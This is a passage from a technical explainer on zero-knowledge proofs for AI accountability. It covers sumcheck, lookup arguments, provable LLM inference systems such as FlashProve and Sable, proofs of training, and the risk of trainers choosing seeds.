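A zero-knowledge proof always reveals the claim it proves, so several claims that are harmless individually can together reveal private data. If the hospital with fewer than ten rare-tumour patients later proves that it has more than eight, it reveals that it has nine.

The server also sees whether the hospital passed. If honest provers always pass, the result reveals nothing about them, but in an approximate test it can. In P4P's norm test, for example, honest vectors close to the limit fail far more often than shorter ones, so a failure suggests a long vector. Talwar notes in the preprint of his paper that definitions of zero knowledge differ on whether the simulator receives the truth of the claim or the result of the check. He uses the second definition, under which the result does not count as a leak,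 so the result needs a separate privacy analysis.

The published sum can reveal far more. In the earlier example, three hospitals held the values 12, 7 and 30, and the servers announced 49. If the second and third hospitals share their values with each other, they can subtract both from 49 and get the first hospital's value, 12. A sum over very few clients has the same problem, so Talwar's protocol includes an optional step in which the servers stop if too few clients pass.

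Adding noise to the sum protects individual clients. Rothblum and colleagues argue that differential zero knowledge is often reasonable because the published result usually has only a differential privacy guarantee anyway. This argument is fair if the designer counts the privacy loss from both the check and the result, since the two add up.

### Noise that both sides draw

Clients can also add the noise themselves before they send anything. This is called local differential privacy, and it protects clients without requiring them to trust any server. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) studies the case where each client has one of k categories, such as a diagnosis. Each client sends a randomised report, and the server estimates how common each category is by correcting for the average effect of the noise.

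In Sun and colleagues' protocol, the client and the server both contribute to the randomness. If the client drew it alone, it could send any report it liked and attribute the result to chance, while a server that drew it could work backwards from the report towards the true category.

1. The client commits to its category and its share of the randomness, and proves that it knows what it committed to.
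2. The server sends its own random share.
3. The client combines the shares, computes its report and proves that the report is correct.

If the client's share is 37 and the server's is 80, their sum modulo 101 is 16. The result is uniformly random as long as either party drew its share honestly and independently of the other's.

Without the first step, a client could wait for the server's share and then try different shares of its own until one produced an acceptable report. If one report in ten were acceptable, this would take about ten tries. The proof would still be valid because the client computed that report correctly.

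The commitment needs a separate blinder, even though it already contains random bits. With three categories, the client's share in one of the tested versions has only 14 bits, so without a blinder the server could try all 49,152 combinations of category and share.

A client can still compute its report and disconnect if it dislikes the result. Verity, an earlier system, prevents this by encrypting the report so that the client cannot read it, but a single yes-or-no answer takes about 24 minutes of computation on each side. Sun and colleagues let clients see their reports, and their protocol takes less than half a second per client, including estimated network delays.

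They also calculated that, in three of the four methods they studied, the error grows in proportion to k, the number of dishonest clients, if those clients can forge reports, but with the square root of k if they can only drop out. Forgers can all send the same report, so their effects add up across many categories. Clients who can only drop out choose whether to send a randomly generated report, but not what it contains, so their effects partly cancel out. With a million clients and 100 categories, causing as much error as the honest noise takes roughly 1,000 forgers or 10,000 clients who can only drop out, ignoring constant factors.

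The fourth method, HST, gives each client a public random vector and collects one bit in return. A forger can only flip the bit, which does about twice as much harm as withholding it. Proofs would therefore improve HST's worst-case error by at most a constant factor, however many categories there are. In the experiments, though, unprotected HST did worse than another method, PI-RAPPOR, with proofs. With 10 per cent of clients dishonest and ε = 1, HST's average error under forgery was up to 2.7 times PI-RAPPOR's under selective dropouts.

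## Proving a whole computation on committed data

Equality tests and norm proofs each check one simple property of a hidden vector. A claim such as "this model gave this answer" depends on billions of steps, and an error in any of them could change the answer. The general methods for proving such claims are decades old, but they weren't fast enough to prove one about a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters in minutes until 2026.

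### From a program to equations

The prover runs the program and writes down every intermediate value. It commits to this list, called the trace, and must then show that each step follows from earlier ones. Cryptographers make the steps checkable by rewriting the program as equations modulo a prime, a process called arithmetisation.

Multiplying a and b to get c becomes the equation ab − c = 0. A conditional takes more equations. If the program returns u when a condition holds and v otherwise, the prover records a number s and a result w. The equation s(s − 1) = 0 forces s to be 0 or 1, and w − su − (1 − s)v = 0 forces w to be u when s is 1 and v when s is 0. Further equations ensure that s is 1 exactly when the condition holds.

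Every left-hand side should be zero. The verifier can test a billion of them together by giving each a random weight and asking for the weighted sum, just as one challenge vector replaced a million equality proofs. If even one equation fails, the sum is almost never zero. But the terms are hidden, and there are too many for the verifier to add up, so the prover has to prove that the sum is zero.

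### The sumcheck protocol

Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sumcheck protocol. In each round, the verifier sends only one random number, and the number of terms in the sum halves.

Suppose a list contains the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the prover claims that they add up to 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101. Two bits, x and y, number the entries from (0,0) to (1,1), and the polynomial f(x, y) = x + 2xy gives the entry at each position.

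1. The prover adds up f over both values of y but leaves x as a variable X. It sends f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 0 and 4, add up to the claimed 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and sends it. At X = 5 the polynomial is 20, so the prover now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends f(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 15, which add up to 20, as they should.
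4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. At Y = 7 the polynomial is 75, so the only remaining claim is that f(5, 7) = 75.
5. The verifier computes f(5, 7) = 5 + 2 · 5 · 7 = 75 and accepts.

A prover that claims a sum of 6 cannot send the true polynomial 4X, because the values of 4X at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It might send 6X, which passes the verifier's check but agrees with 4X only at X = 0. If the challenge is 5, the prover must then support the false claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 30. It can send 5 + 20Y, which agrees with the true polynomial only at Y = 0. At the challenge 7, 5 + 20Y equals 145, or 44 modulo 101, but the verifier computes f(5, 7) = 75.

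Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places. In each round, a false claim therefore turns into a true one with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Over n rounds, the soundness error is at most

n · d / |F|,

where n is the number of variables, d is the highest degree in any one variable and |F| is the number of elements in the field. In the example it is 2/101.

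The list can be very long, because doubling its length adds only one round. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that draws these challenges from a field of about 2^124 elements. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, so with a degree of 3 the error is about 90/2^124, or less than 2^−117.

A single proof in Sable uses about half a million challenges, and the prover computes them all by hashing. The soundness error in each round is so small that a cheater cannot produce a passing proof by retrying one round at a time.

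In the last step of the example, the verifier knew the formula for f. If the list is hidden, the prover must instead open its commitment at the random point (5, 7) without revealing the list. Polynomial commitments allow this. Sable builds them from Reed–Solomon codes and hash trees, and Solberg relies only on the proven range for proximity tests, not on the conjecture that failed in 2025. The whole protocol has an error of 2^−103 per attempt, including 30 bits of security from compulsory extra hashing.

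Sumcheck messages are not zero-knowledge by themselves. From the message 4X, the verifier learns that the first two entries add up to 0 and the last two to 4. Systems that need to hide the data use randomness to mask these messages.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of the work in running a neural network is matrix multiplication, and sumcheck is particularly good at checking it. Take a small product, leaving out the modulus to keep the numbers readable:

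| A | B | C = AB |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 for the rows and 2 for the columns. The two rows get the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, and the two columns get the weights 1 − 2 = −1 and 2. Combining the rows of A gives −2 · (1, 2) + 3 · (3, 4) = (7, 8), and combining the columns of B gives (7, 9). Combining both the rows and the columns of C gives 121, which matches the inner product of (7, 8) and (7, 9), since 49 + 72 = 121.

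The claim that C is the product of A and B is now a claim about the sum 49 + 72, which the prover can prove with sumcheck. The prover sends the polynomial (7 + K)(7 + 2K), which equals 49 at K = 0 and 72 at K = 1. If the next challenge is K = 4, the prover must then show that a number computed from A times a number computed from B equals 11 · 15 = 165. The prover shows that 11 and 15 are correct by opening its commitments to A and B at one random point each.

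This is close to Freivalds' check, but the verifier never needs to see the matrices, so an auditor with only a commitment to a company's secret model weights can use it. The row weights also require little randomness. For larger matrices, the verifier picks several random numbers and multiplies them together to get each row's weight, using 1 − r in place of r wherever the row's number has a 0 in binary. Thirty random numbers are enough for a billion row weights.

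The prover's extra work is small too. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but combining their rows and columns takes only about two million. Solberg's prover works backwards through the network, turning a claim about each layer's output into claims about that layer's weights and its input, which is the previous layer's output. At the end, the only claims left are about the public prompt and the weights, and the prover checks the claims about the weights against the commitment.

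### Rounding and lookup tables

Most of the difficulty comes from the steps between the matrix products. Finite fields have only whole numbers, but neural networks use decimal fractions, so the designer first has to quantise the model by rounding its numbers to small integers with a common scale. In Sable, weights are integers between −127 and 127.

Small fields make provers fast because each element fits in a single machine word, but sums can wrap around. Sable's trace uses a prime of about 2 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach about 528 million, so it doesn't wrap around. Solberg had to prove size limits like this for every step to rule out the wraparound trick from the norm proofs. zkLLM, a 2024 system, avoids the problem by using a much larger prime, which makes arithmetic slower.

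After each product, the model scales the result back down and rounds it, and the prover must prove this step too. To divide 1,000 by 64 and round to the nearest integer, the prover adds 32 and writes 1,032 = 64 · 16 + 8, so the answer is the quotient, 16. The proof must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 63, because otherwise the prover could claim that the answer is 5, with a remainder of 712.

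Polynomials describe such limits badly, and activation functions even worse. An activation function is a simple curve that a network applies to each number between matrix products. For example, ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The usual solution is to publish a table of all allowed input-output pairs and prove that every pair in the trace appears in it.

A popular method for this, called LogUp, uses fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the trace contains 2, 5 and 2. The prover commits to how often each table entry occurs, here 0, 2 and 1 times. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

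1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5).

If the trace contained a 3, the left side would include 1/(Z − 3), which the right side could match only by a rare coincidence. For input-output pairs, the verifier first combines each input and output into one number using a random weight.

A cheater can defeat LogUp by repeating a forbidden value as many times as the prime modulus. Modulo 101, for example, a cheater can put the forbidden value 3 into the trace 101 times, and the 101 copies of 1/(Z − 3) add up to 0. With a prime of about 2 billion, the cheater needs about 2 billion copies, but a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) has room for them because it makes about 720 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 726 groups, each too small for the trick to work.

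Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, needs several lookups. It normally takes the exponential of every score and divides by the total. Sable subtracts each score from the highest one and looks up the exponential of the negated difference in a table whose values run from 0 to 1,024. The top score gets 1,024, and a score one unit below it gets 377. Sable then adds up these values and multiplies each by the reciprocal of the total, which it looks up in a second table. Anything below about 1/2,048 of the largest weight becomes zero, so softmax in the proved model differs slightly from the original.

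### Floating-point hardware

Companies usually run their models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums among many cores, and the order of addition can change with the software or the number of requests they process together.

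These differences are tiny, but a language model picks one token at a time, and each token influences all later ones. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks and so change the rest of the reply. The same model can then give different answers to the same prompt on two machines, and a proof cannot show that either answer is the exact result. Most proof systems therefore replace the floating-point model with an integer version that always gives the same result, and prove the integer computation instead.

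### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, the best-known system of this kind, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare. The model provider commits to its weights once and then proves, for each request, that the committed model produced the reply.

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, and the prover's work grows mostly with the smaller number. Anthropic used public 4-bit weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics chip, proved 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, with each batch taking about 221 to 226 seconds. The rate fell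 to 17 tokens a second for a single request.

The other main figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a graphics chip.
- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.
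- Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model on eight H100s with vLLM, a common serving program, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute for a single request of that size, which is roughly 900 times as fast, though some of the difference may be due to hardware.

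The rate of 111 tokens a second includes the prompt. By default, each proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only one output token, the most likely continuation of that window. A batch of 24 proofs therefore checks 24 output tokens and takes about nine seconds of GPU time for each. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard that doesn't require each token to be the most likely one.

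FlashProve has other limits. Solberg points out that it does not check random sampling, which most chatbots use to vary their replies, and that a provider can cut a reply short and still prove the shortened one. Requests cannot exceed 1,024 tokens, far less than a typical document. Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

FlashProve's proofs rely on hash functions, so the elliptic-curve weaknesses of December 2026 do not affect them.

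### Machine-checked guarantees

Anthropic's Claude helped build FlashProve. Because an AI system's design choices can be hard to audit, the team proved the protocol's main security guarantees (completeness, soundness and zero knowledge) in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

They also cover a slow verifier written in Lean itself. The verifier for everyday use is a separate C++ program. The two agreed on every test proof, but tests cannot rule out a forged proof that only the C++ program accepts. An auditor could run both for an important claim.

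Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean theorems state the right guarantees, since Lean checks only that the proofs are correct.

No formal proof covers the prover program. This matters more for privacy than for soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims however the prover works. If a bug makes the prover reuse its random masks, for example, its proofs could reveal information about the weights and still pass every check.

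### How other systems compare

Sable also appeared in November 2026, and Solberg compares it with FlashProve and zkLLM. The last column gives the time in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). For FlashProve, the time is based only on the parameters the model uses for each token.

| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Time per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 ps |
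| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion in use | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 ps |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 ps |

Both newer systems are more than 40 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure. Hardware explains part of the gap, since Sable's chip has 3.5 times as many processing cores as zkLLM's and runs them faster. FlashProve and Sable have nearly equal figures, but Sable's is for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. On a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, Sable took 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve.

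The proofs also differ in what they cover. Sable checks every token the model generates, including the random sampling, and checks that the reply ended where it should. It handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and they are much larger, at about 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens.

Sable would be a poor choice for a company with secret weights. Each proof opens the encoded weights at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million, and anyone who has seen half of the places can reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 requests per batch.

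The overheads are hard to compare because each system uses a different baseline. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference with Sable's own integer version of the model, while FlashProve reports 70 to 95 times. Compared with faster 8-bit floating-point software, Sable's factor is about 90. The measured work also includes generating 16 tokens one by one, which is slow. The 8-bit software reads the 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, and Sable's proving takes about 200 times as long as that reading alone.

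Solberg puts the cost of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, assuming the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. At the same hourly price, one of FlashProve's 1,024-token proofs would cost about 0.65 cents. A regulator or hospital could easily afford to prove an important answer, but a company could not afford to prove billions of routine ones.

Proof size is a bigger obstacle for ordinary users, who would have to download many megabytes to check a few lines of text. A possible solution is recursion, in which the prover gives a second, smaller proof that a verifier would accept the first. *ZK-DeepSeek*, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), uses recursion to keep its proofs the same size however large the computation is. Solberg estimates that a first layer of recursion would add about 10 per cent to Sable's proving time, but has built only part of that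 layer.

### The proved model and the served model

A proof about an integer model is useful only if the provider serves that model. On two sets of text, the most likely token under FlashProve's integer version differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would match the integer version at every token less than one time in a thousand. An honest provider serving the 16-bit model could therefore almost never prove such a reply exactly.

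The provider could serve the integer model instead, but would lose some quality and speed. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3 per cent of positions, though many of the differences may be between equally good words. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Sable's serving software takes 1.86 seconds for a job that the 8-bit floating-point software finishes in about 1.06.

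*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking the floating-point computation itself instead of an integer version. The provider runs its usual software, commits to the intermediate values and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct within the expected rounding error. Each sampled step starts from committed inputs, so small errors cannot build up from one step to the next. This also avoids a problem known from approximate norm tests, where an honest prover's occasional failures leak information.

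Sampling weakens the guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider can skip or falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. If at least half of it is bad, each sample finds a bad step with probability at least 1/2, so 105 samples all miss with probability at most 2^−105. Even a cheater who makes 2^64 attempts succeeds with probability at most 2^−41. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

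Song's choice is sensible against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because nearly every step is then wrong, but it gives little protection against someone who changes a few important tokens. The system is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Its main tests used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof for that model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

Auditors can also reduce the computation by asking for exact proofs of only some replies. FlashProve can prove replies after the provider has sent them. Proving one in a thousand would add 7 to 10 per cent to the provider's GPU time. If the provider used a different model for 1 per cent of requests, the auditor would need 459 proofs for a 99 per cent chance of detecting it, the same number as in the spot checks of records. At one proof per thousand requests, that would take about 459,000 requests. The provider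 must not know in advance which requests the auditor will choose, and it must serve a model whose replies it can prove.

### What a proof of inference establishes

A valid proof of inference shows that the committed model gives this output for this input. To use the proof, the user needs to know which model the commitment belongs to. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights if the model is open. With a secret model, the user needs a trustworthy record that links the commitment to the model's name or to the results of an evaluation.

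Users also need to check the input, because providers often put their own instructions in front of the user's prompt, and these can change the answer completely. In Sable, the user must receive the whole input and compare it with the one in the proof. For random sampling, the user contributes a fresh random number to the seed, so the provider cannot simply pick the reply it prefers. The provider can still refuse to answer until it gets a seed it likes, so Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

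A proof of inference does not show whether the output is right. If a hospital's model reports that a brain scan is clear when it shows a tumour, the proof for that report is still valid. But a proof can link an output to test results for the model. Suppose an independent laboratory has tested the committed model on 10,000 scans and found that it misses 3 per cent of tumours. A doctor who checks the proof then knows that the laboratory tested the same model that read the scan, not a better one supplied only for the test.

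The commitment gives no information about where the weights came from. A company could train a model on stolen scans, commit to it and produce a valid proof for every answer.

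## Proving what a model was trained on

A company that wants to show where its weights came from needs a proof of training, which links a committed model to a committed dataset. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, introduced the general notion. The trainer publishes one commitment to its dataset D and another to its finished model M, and proves that

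M = Train(D, s).

Train is a public training algorithm. The seed s is a short number that determines every random choice in the run, such as the initial weights and the order of the records. The verifier learns that the equation holds without seeing the data or the weights.

Training is a long series of small steps, so the usual approach is to prove each step. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts the value wx for an input x. It starts at w = 0 and learns from two records, (2, 6) and (1, 1), in which the second number is the correct answer y. Each step applies the rule

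new w = w − 0.1 · (wx − y) · x.

Training on the record (2, 6) moves the weight w from 0 to 1.2, and training on (1, 1) then moves it to 1.18. The trainer commits to all three values of w and proves that each value after the first follows from the one before. It also uses a path through a hash tree to prove that each record is in the committed dataset. The weight at the end of one step is the weight at the start of the next, so the proofs form a chain from the initial weights to the finished model. The same two records in the opposite order give 1.26, so the proof must also fix the order.

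In a real network, each training step runs a batch of records through the model, works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, and updates the weights. Sumcheck and lookup tables can handle all of this, but the prover has far more to prove than for inference. Training also runs for a long time, carries its state from step to step and is often randomised, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

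Besides checking the training steps, the verifier should require that the initial weights come from the seed or from an earlier model whose origin it accepts. Otherwise, a trainer could take a model trained on stolen scans, run ten training steps correctly on licensed scans, and get a valid proof.

Companies may also dislike having to reveal their training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training do not hide this procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the verifier needs it to check the proof.

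### Kaizen and its successors

A verifier could check a separate proof for each of a million training steps, but it would have to download every proof. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), gives the verifier one short proof for the whole training run. At each step, the prover does the following.

1. Train. The prover computes the gradient on a batch of records and updates the weights.
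2. Commit. It commits to the new weights.
3. Prove the step. It uses a sumcheck-based proof system, built for gradient descent, to prove that the new weights follow from the old weights and the batch.
4. Include the past. It proves that a verifier would accept the proof for all the earlier steps, and merges this with the proof of the current step.

Recursion, which other systems use to shrink proofs of inference, lets the prover stop after any number of steps and hand over only the latest commitment and proof. It normally adds a lot of work because the prover has to prove a verifier's computation at every step. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reduced this work with polynomial commitments that the prover can combine. Their prover was 43 times as fast as one using generic recursive proofs and needed less than 1/200 of the memory.

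Kaizen was tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. The February 2024 preprint reports that proving took 22 minutes per training step. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps. Liang and colleagues quote later figures of 882 seconds (14.7 minutes) per step for proving, 1.63 megabytes for the proof and 130 milliseconds for checking it. At this batch size, one pass through 50,000 images takes 3,125 steps, which would take 32 days to prove even at the faster speed. Training usually needs many passes.

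Kaizen was an early system of this kind, but Sun and Zhang (2023) had already presented *zkDL* as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. zkDL is also much faster per step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, quote a time for it of less than a second per update for 10 million parameters. Kaizen's main advance was a proof that stays the same size however long the training runs.

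In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) later built a faster system with the same property for recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time. Its proofs are about a tenth the size of Kaizen's, and a verifier can check one in 20 milliseconds. The two systems prove training for different kinds of network, so their times are only roughly comparable.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights fixed. The table includes two systems for LoRA from Xia and colleagues' review.

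| System | Model | Proving time per step | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million parameters | 882 s | The whole run |
| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12 million | 70 s | The whole run |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s | One step |
| VFT | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 s | The whole run |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. For the largest model, 1,000 steps would take about four minutes to run and nearly three days to prove.

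A proof of fine-tuning can also enforce rules about the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the trainer uses a record from outside the permitted set, skips or reorders updates, changes the settings, or breaks a data quota.

### Who chooses the seed

A proof of training shows that a given dataset and seed produce a given model, but not how many other seeds the trainer tried. Suppose a hospital trains a tumour detector whose test accuracy varies with the seed, averaging 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of 1,000 runs will typically reach about 93 per cent. The hospital can prove that run without mentioning the other 999, even though part of the extra accuracy is probably luck that won't carry over to new patients.

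A dishonest trainer can also bias a model by choosing the random seed, even if it then runs the training algorithm correctly. If one seed in a thousand gives a model that treats some group of patients badly, a trainer that tries a thousand seeds has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one such model. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) make this objection to earlier proofs of training in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*.

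The trainer should therefore not control the seed. Once it has committed to the dataset and the settings, it can draw the seed jointly with the verifier, as clients and servers do with noise for local differential privacy. If there is no single verifier, a public source of random numbers can supply the verifier's share of the randomness, as long as it publishes its number after the trainer commits.

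Hashing the dataset commitment to get the seed leaves the trainer in control of the seed. The commitment contains a random blinder, so the trainer can pick a new blinder and get a new seed without changing any records.

A fair seed doesn't help if the trainer can start again with a new one. A hospital that dislikes its finished model could drop fifty scans, commit to the rest and ask for another seed. Each run would have a valid proof, and the hospital could publish the model it liked best. The verifier can make this harder by keeping a public log of commitments, issuing one seed for each, and counting abandoned runs as failures, though a trainer might register its next attempt under another name.

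A proof that starts from the committed dataset cannot detect experiments that the trainer ran before its first commitment. These experiments are less useful when the seed comes from an outside source, because the trainer can learn how a dataset tends to behave but not which seed it will get. The trainer can still change that tendency by choosing which scans to leave out, and the proof cannot detect this either.

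### Proving that a model is near the optimum

For some models, the random seed hardly matters because all successful training runs produce nearly the same model. Tan and colleagues use this to prove that the finished model is good without proving how the trainer found it.

For the two records above, the total error is

E(w) = ½(2w − 6)² + ½(w − 1)².

Its gradient is 5w − 13, which is zero only at w = 2.6. Suppose the trainer has committed to w = 2.7. The gradient there is 0.5, and since it rises by 5 for every unit of w, the optimum must be 0.5/5 = 0.1 away. The trainer can prove this with one calculation over the dataset, whether it trained for ten steps or ten million. For a model with many weights, a standard inequality gives

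distance to the optimum ≤ length of the gradient / m,

where m is the smallest rate at which the gradient changes in any direction.

Tan and colleagues use the term "optimum vicinity" for a guarantee that the trained model is a small distance from the optimal model. The size of the statement being proved does not depend on the number of training steps. They also found that models with this guarantee behave like the optimal model, which a proof of every training step does not ensure.

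The guarantee holds only if training is a convex optimisation problem, which roughly means that the error is shaped like a bowl. Limiting the distance as above also requires the bowl to curve upwards in every direction, so that it has a single lowest point. Logistic regression, a simple method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, meets both conditions if the trainer adds a small penalty for large weights.

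A deep network has no single best set of weights, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives different weights but exactly the same predictions. The gradient can also vanish at a poor model or at one that contains a backdoor. For a deep network, a small gradient therefore shows only that further training would change little.

Even for convex models, the trainer can choose any model within the permitted distance of the optimum. The verifier has to set that distance small enough that the choice makes little difference. The trainer can also choose the dataset, which determines the optimum.

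### Checking decision trees

Hospitals and banks keep much of their data in tables, for which decision trees often work better than neural networks. A decision tree puts a record through a series of tests, such as whether the patient's blood pressure is above 140, and ends in a leaf that holds a number. XGBoost, a widely used program, builds many trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

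XGBoost builds a tree by trying many questions at each branching point and keeping the one with the highest "gain", a measure of how much the question improves the predictions. Proving this directly is slow because the prover has to sort hidden records into branches without revealing where any of them go. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the finished trees.

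1. The prover runs every record through every tree and commits to the leaf it reaches.
2. For each tree, it starts at the leaves and works up to the root, adding up the gradients of the records at each branching point.
3. It uses these totals to prove that every question in the tree has the highest gain and that every leaf holds the right number.

XGBoost has to build its trees one after another, but the checks of different trees can run in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that the check accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it from that dataset. Their version of the algorithm has no random seed, so a trainer can get a different model only by changing the dataset or the settings.

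Comparing two gains securely is difficult. The prover writes their difference in binary, and the first bit shows whether it is negative. In arithmetic modulo 101, a cheater can write 10 in seven bits as either 0001010 or 1101111, because the second is 111, which equals 10 modulo 101. The cheater can therefore make a positive difference look negative and pass off an inferior question as the best one. Modulo 127, only 0 has two seven-bit forms, 0000000 and 1111111, and a small extra proof rules out the second. ZKBoost uses a much larger prime of the same form, 2^n − 1.

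With 100 trees, the proof for a breast cancer dataset of 569 records took 19 minutes on a fast local network, and the two parties exchanged 52 gigabytes. For 30,000 credit card customers, it took 22 minutes and 61 gigabytes, so the number of records has little effect on either. Rounding the numbers for the proof changed the models' accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The main drawback is that the verifier has to take part in a live exchange, so a hospital would have to repeat the proof for every regulator or insurer that wanted to check it.

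### What zkLLMPoT proves

Liang and colleagues call zkLLMPoT, published in October 2026, a "proof of training" for large language models, but it proves no training steps. Its claim is

v = L(f_θ(S)),

where θ stands for the committed weights, S for texts chosen by the auditor, f_θ(S) for the model's predictions on those texts, and L for a way of scoring them, such as the loss. The proof shows that the committed checkpoint gets the score v. It does not mention a training dataset, so a company that had copied the weights from a competitor could pass.

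The auditor fixes the scoring method and the range of acceptable scores in advance, but reveals the texts only after the company has committed to its weights. This prevents the company from training the model to do well on those texts.

Comparing two committed checkpoints can provide indirect evidence of what a model was trained on. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A drop of that size would suggest that a company had trained on biomedical text, but would not show whose text it was or whether the company had a right to use it.

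The proof covers a single run of the model, so the computation it requires does not depend on how long training took. Liang and colleagues estimate proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens of text. They measured the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results instead of timing complete proofs, so a finished system could be slower. They compare these times with Kaizen's 882 seconds per step, but Kaizen proves a stronger claim.

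zkLLMPoT's commitments use an elliptic curve for pairing-based cryptography, which is on the NSA's December 2026 list, so a break could let a company change its model after seeing the auditor's texts.

A regulator that wants to know what a model can do may prefer zkLLMPoT's claim over a proof of training, but that claim would be of little help to a patient who wants to know whether a company used their scans.

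### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can check a training run by repeating parts of it, which takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) set out the basic method. The trainer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and records the data used between checkpoints. The verifier later picks some segments of the run, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier has to see the weights and the data, so the method suits an auditor whom the trainer trusts with both.

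The results rarely match exactly, because floating-point rounding varies between runs and the small differences grow as training continues. *Proof-of-Learning* found that saving a checkpoint about once per pass through the data kept the error well below the error from repeating the whole run. Making the processor's operations deterministic slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and still left a significant error.

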